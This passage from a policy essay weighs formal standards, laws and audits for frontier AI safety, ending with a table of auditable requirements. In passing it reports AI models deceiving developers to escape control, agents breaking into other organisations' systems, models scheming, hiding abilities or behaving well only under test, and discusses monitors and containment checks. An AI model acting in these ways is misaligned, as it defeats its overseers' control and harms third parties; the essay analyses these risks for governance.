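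Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, its developer would not obviously have to report it.

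New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's new law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If auditors can judge each developer only against its own framework, two companies with very different thresholds could both pass.

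Two other organisations could help supply common criteria. NIST published its profile for generative AI in 2024 and has named AI testing methods among the subjects most ready for standardisation. It can publish its voluntary guidance without an international ballot. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical guidance for developers and aims to enable standardised tests of capabilities. Its members know the subject better than almost anyone, but the criteria they recommend would also apply to them.

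### The case for standards as the main route

Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case for using international standards. The risks of advanced AI cross borders, and governments are slow to agree on treaties. International standards bodies already bring together experts from competing countries, and companies spread the standards by asking their suppliers to conform. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards. A good safety standard could therefore reach companies in countries that would not pass the same requirements into law.

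The spread of ISO/IEC 42001 gives this argument some support. No law required the four large developers to seek certificates, and Anthropic had one within 13 months of the standard's publication. Anda Bologa, in a 2026 article for the policy institute CEPA, calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark" and argues that the market is already deciding what counts as safe while governments struggle to find alternatives. Bologa also notes that the certificate cannot guarantee that Claude is safe from misuse or that Gemini is free from bias.

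However, ISO/IEC 42001 was fairly easy for these companies to accept because it lets them set their own thresholds. Its success does not show that they would voluntarily adopt a standard that could stop a profitable release. Customers who ask for certificates mostly want to know whether a product is safe for their own business. A bank buying an AI assistant, for example, has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that protect the public from biological weapons.

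Developers have made some commitments that could cost them money. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants standards bodies to make such frameworks more precise, and notes that observers could reasonably disagree about thresholds such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's 2023 framework.

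Pistillo proposes a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model must be able to tell a test from ordinary use before it can behave well only during tests. Evaluators could test for that skill separately and get a warning before the model misuses it. Companies would adopt the list by reference, so outsiders could compare their frameworks.

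This use of a standard is promising because the committee answers a technical question and leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable. The approach depends on dangerous abilities developing through steps that experts can identify in advance, and a model might develop the same abilities through steps that are not on the list. Companies could also choose not to adopt the standard, or adopt the list but set weak responses to the steps on it.

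### The case for standards alongside a binding law

If the market does not reward developers for protecting third parties, a law can require them to do so. Legislators rarely know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and any method they wrote into a statute would soon be out of date. On this view, the law should set out who has a duty, who enforces it and the penalties for ignoring it, and standards should specify the methods. Developers that had made no voluntary commitments would then have to meet the same requirements as the careful ones.

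Europe's experience supports the division of labour, because EN 18286 turned part of the AI Act into checkable requirements. But lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems when the standards were late. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule without any harmonised standard, because the Code was available instead. A frontier law should therefore set a fixed date for its duties, with interim guidance ready in case the standard is late.

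The Illinois audits could be a good test of the combination. The law creates a demand for common criteria by 2028, and a standards body that starts soon might have at least a first version ready by then. Without common criteria, auditors may check only that every document is in place, as they can with ISO/IEC 42001, because that is easiest.

Standards are also limited because most countries have no such law for them to support. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements in areas such as incident reporting and control over deployment. The countries are not a representative sample, and the researchers used only public information, so the true situation may be better or worse. But voluntary standards may be the only common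 rules some countries have for several years.

### The case that standards are too slow and too open to industry influence

When ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-4. ISO/IEC projects have a 36-month limit, so a committee that started a standard for frontier AI that month could still have been finishing its text on schedule in the summer of 2026. That summer, agents were breaking into other organisations' systems, and the committee's experts might not have thought to include a rule on containing agents in tests.

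Companies' own policies also become outdated quickly. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's framework of December 2023 did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A year later, evaluators reported signs of scheming in a newer OpenAI model. OpenAI could revise its framework at any time, whereas a standards committee would need another ballot to change a standard.

Industry influence over standards is probably a greater worry for frontier AI than for AI in general. Only a few companies have trained frontier models, and they hold much of the evidence about what goes wrong. Their employees would be among the best-informed people on any committee and could argue, sometimes correctly, that a strict requirement was impractical. Just over a quarter of the votes can block an ISO/IEC text, so a few governments that wanted to protect their own developers could weaken it.

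The record supports the complaint that formal standards are too slow more clearly than the complaint that industry has too much influence over them. The Code of Practice took about ten months to draft, two months longer than the AI Act allowed but far less than a formal standard takes. The Commission's figures suggest that industry does not hold a majority on the European AI committee, but those figures are hard to check. Developers also have influence over the alternatives to formal standards, since they run the Frontier Model Forum and took part in the consultations on the Code. A regulator with its own technical staff would be more independent, but it would have to compete with developers to hire them.

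Speed matters much less for some requirements than for others. A list of biological tests might be out of date within months, but a rule that a developer must set its threshold before seeing the results would have been sensible in 2023 and will probably still be sensible in 2033. The objection is therefore a good reason to leave test methods and numbers out of a formal standard, but a weak reason to have no standard at all.

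### What an auditable frontier standard would contain

The table gives an invented requirement for each of the five tasks and evidence an auditor could check. None of the requirements depends on the auditor's opinion of the developer's values.

| Task | Possible requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | The developer shall test the model without its safeguards, and with at least the tools, attempts and computing time that users will have | Records of the test settings; results when an independent evaluator repeats some of the tests |
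| Setting thresholds | The developer shall publish each threshold, and the harm it is meant to prevent, before testing begins | The dates of publication and of the first test |
| Securing weights | The developer shall keep a record of every copy of the weights and have an independent team try to steal one each year | A comparison of the record with the storage systems; the team's report |
| Containing models in tests | The developer shall check from inside the test environment that the model has no unapproved connections, and shall monitor every run | Results of the checks; the monitor's response to a harmless violation that the auditor has planted |
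| Deciding on release | The developer shall not release a model that has crossed a threshold until the safeguards for that threshold have passed their tests | Test results and a signed, dated decision |

The rule on thresholds would stop a developer from choosing a threshold after measuring, as the recruitment agency could. The rule on release should also cover wide use inside the company, because a model can do damage before any customer sees it.

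The containment rule would have to apply to suppliers, since the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's three incidents was in another company's environment. The rule would not have been enough for the UK institute's test, in which the model was supposed to have internet access. For such tests, the standard could require a written limit on what the model may do online and a person who can stop it immediately. Planting a violation is a better check than reading a sample of runs, because it shows whether the monitor reacts when something goes wrong.

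A standard should also require developers to report serious incidents in testing to the authorities and other developers, even when nobody gets hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish theirs, so every other developer could look for the same fault, but a less open company might have kept quiet.

These requirements do not specify how high the thresholds should be. A committee that includes developers should probably not decide how much catastrophic risk the public must accept. In American aviation, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and engineers use standards to show that an aircraft meets it. A frontier AI standard could work the same way, with a legislature or regulator setting the limit. Regulators may not yet be able to express that limit as a probability, but they could at least name the capabilities that no company may release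 without specified safeguards.

A list of separate checks will not be enough for some decisions. Pistillo recommends safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A developer might argue that a model cannot help a terrorist because it lacks certain knowledge, and support this with tests. An auditor could look for missing evidence and steps that do not follow. Two auditors might still disagree about whether the whole argument is convincing, so the standard should require the developer to publish the auditor's doubts with the verdict.

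The test methods could go in a separate document that NIST or a similar body revises every few months. Under ISO/IEC drafting rules, an undated reference points to the latest edition, so the tests could change without a new ballot on the standard. National bodies might dislike this, because they would be voting for requirements that someone else could later make stricter or weaker. To address this, they could limit the reference to methods and keep every duty in the standard itself.

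The requirement for competent auditors may be the hardest to meet. ISO/IEC 42006 requires one year of AI-related work, which would not prepare anyone to repeat a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, or to judge whether a model was hiding its abilities. Ziosi and colleagues add that realistic tests are often slow and expensive, and that some could themselves create security risks. Few people outside the developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can do this work, so government evaluators would probably have to run the most dangerous tests while private auditors checked the rest.
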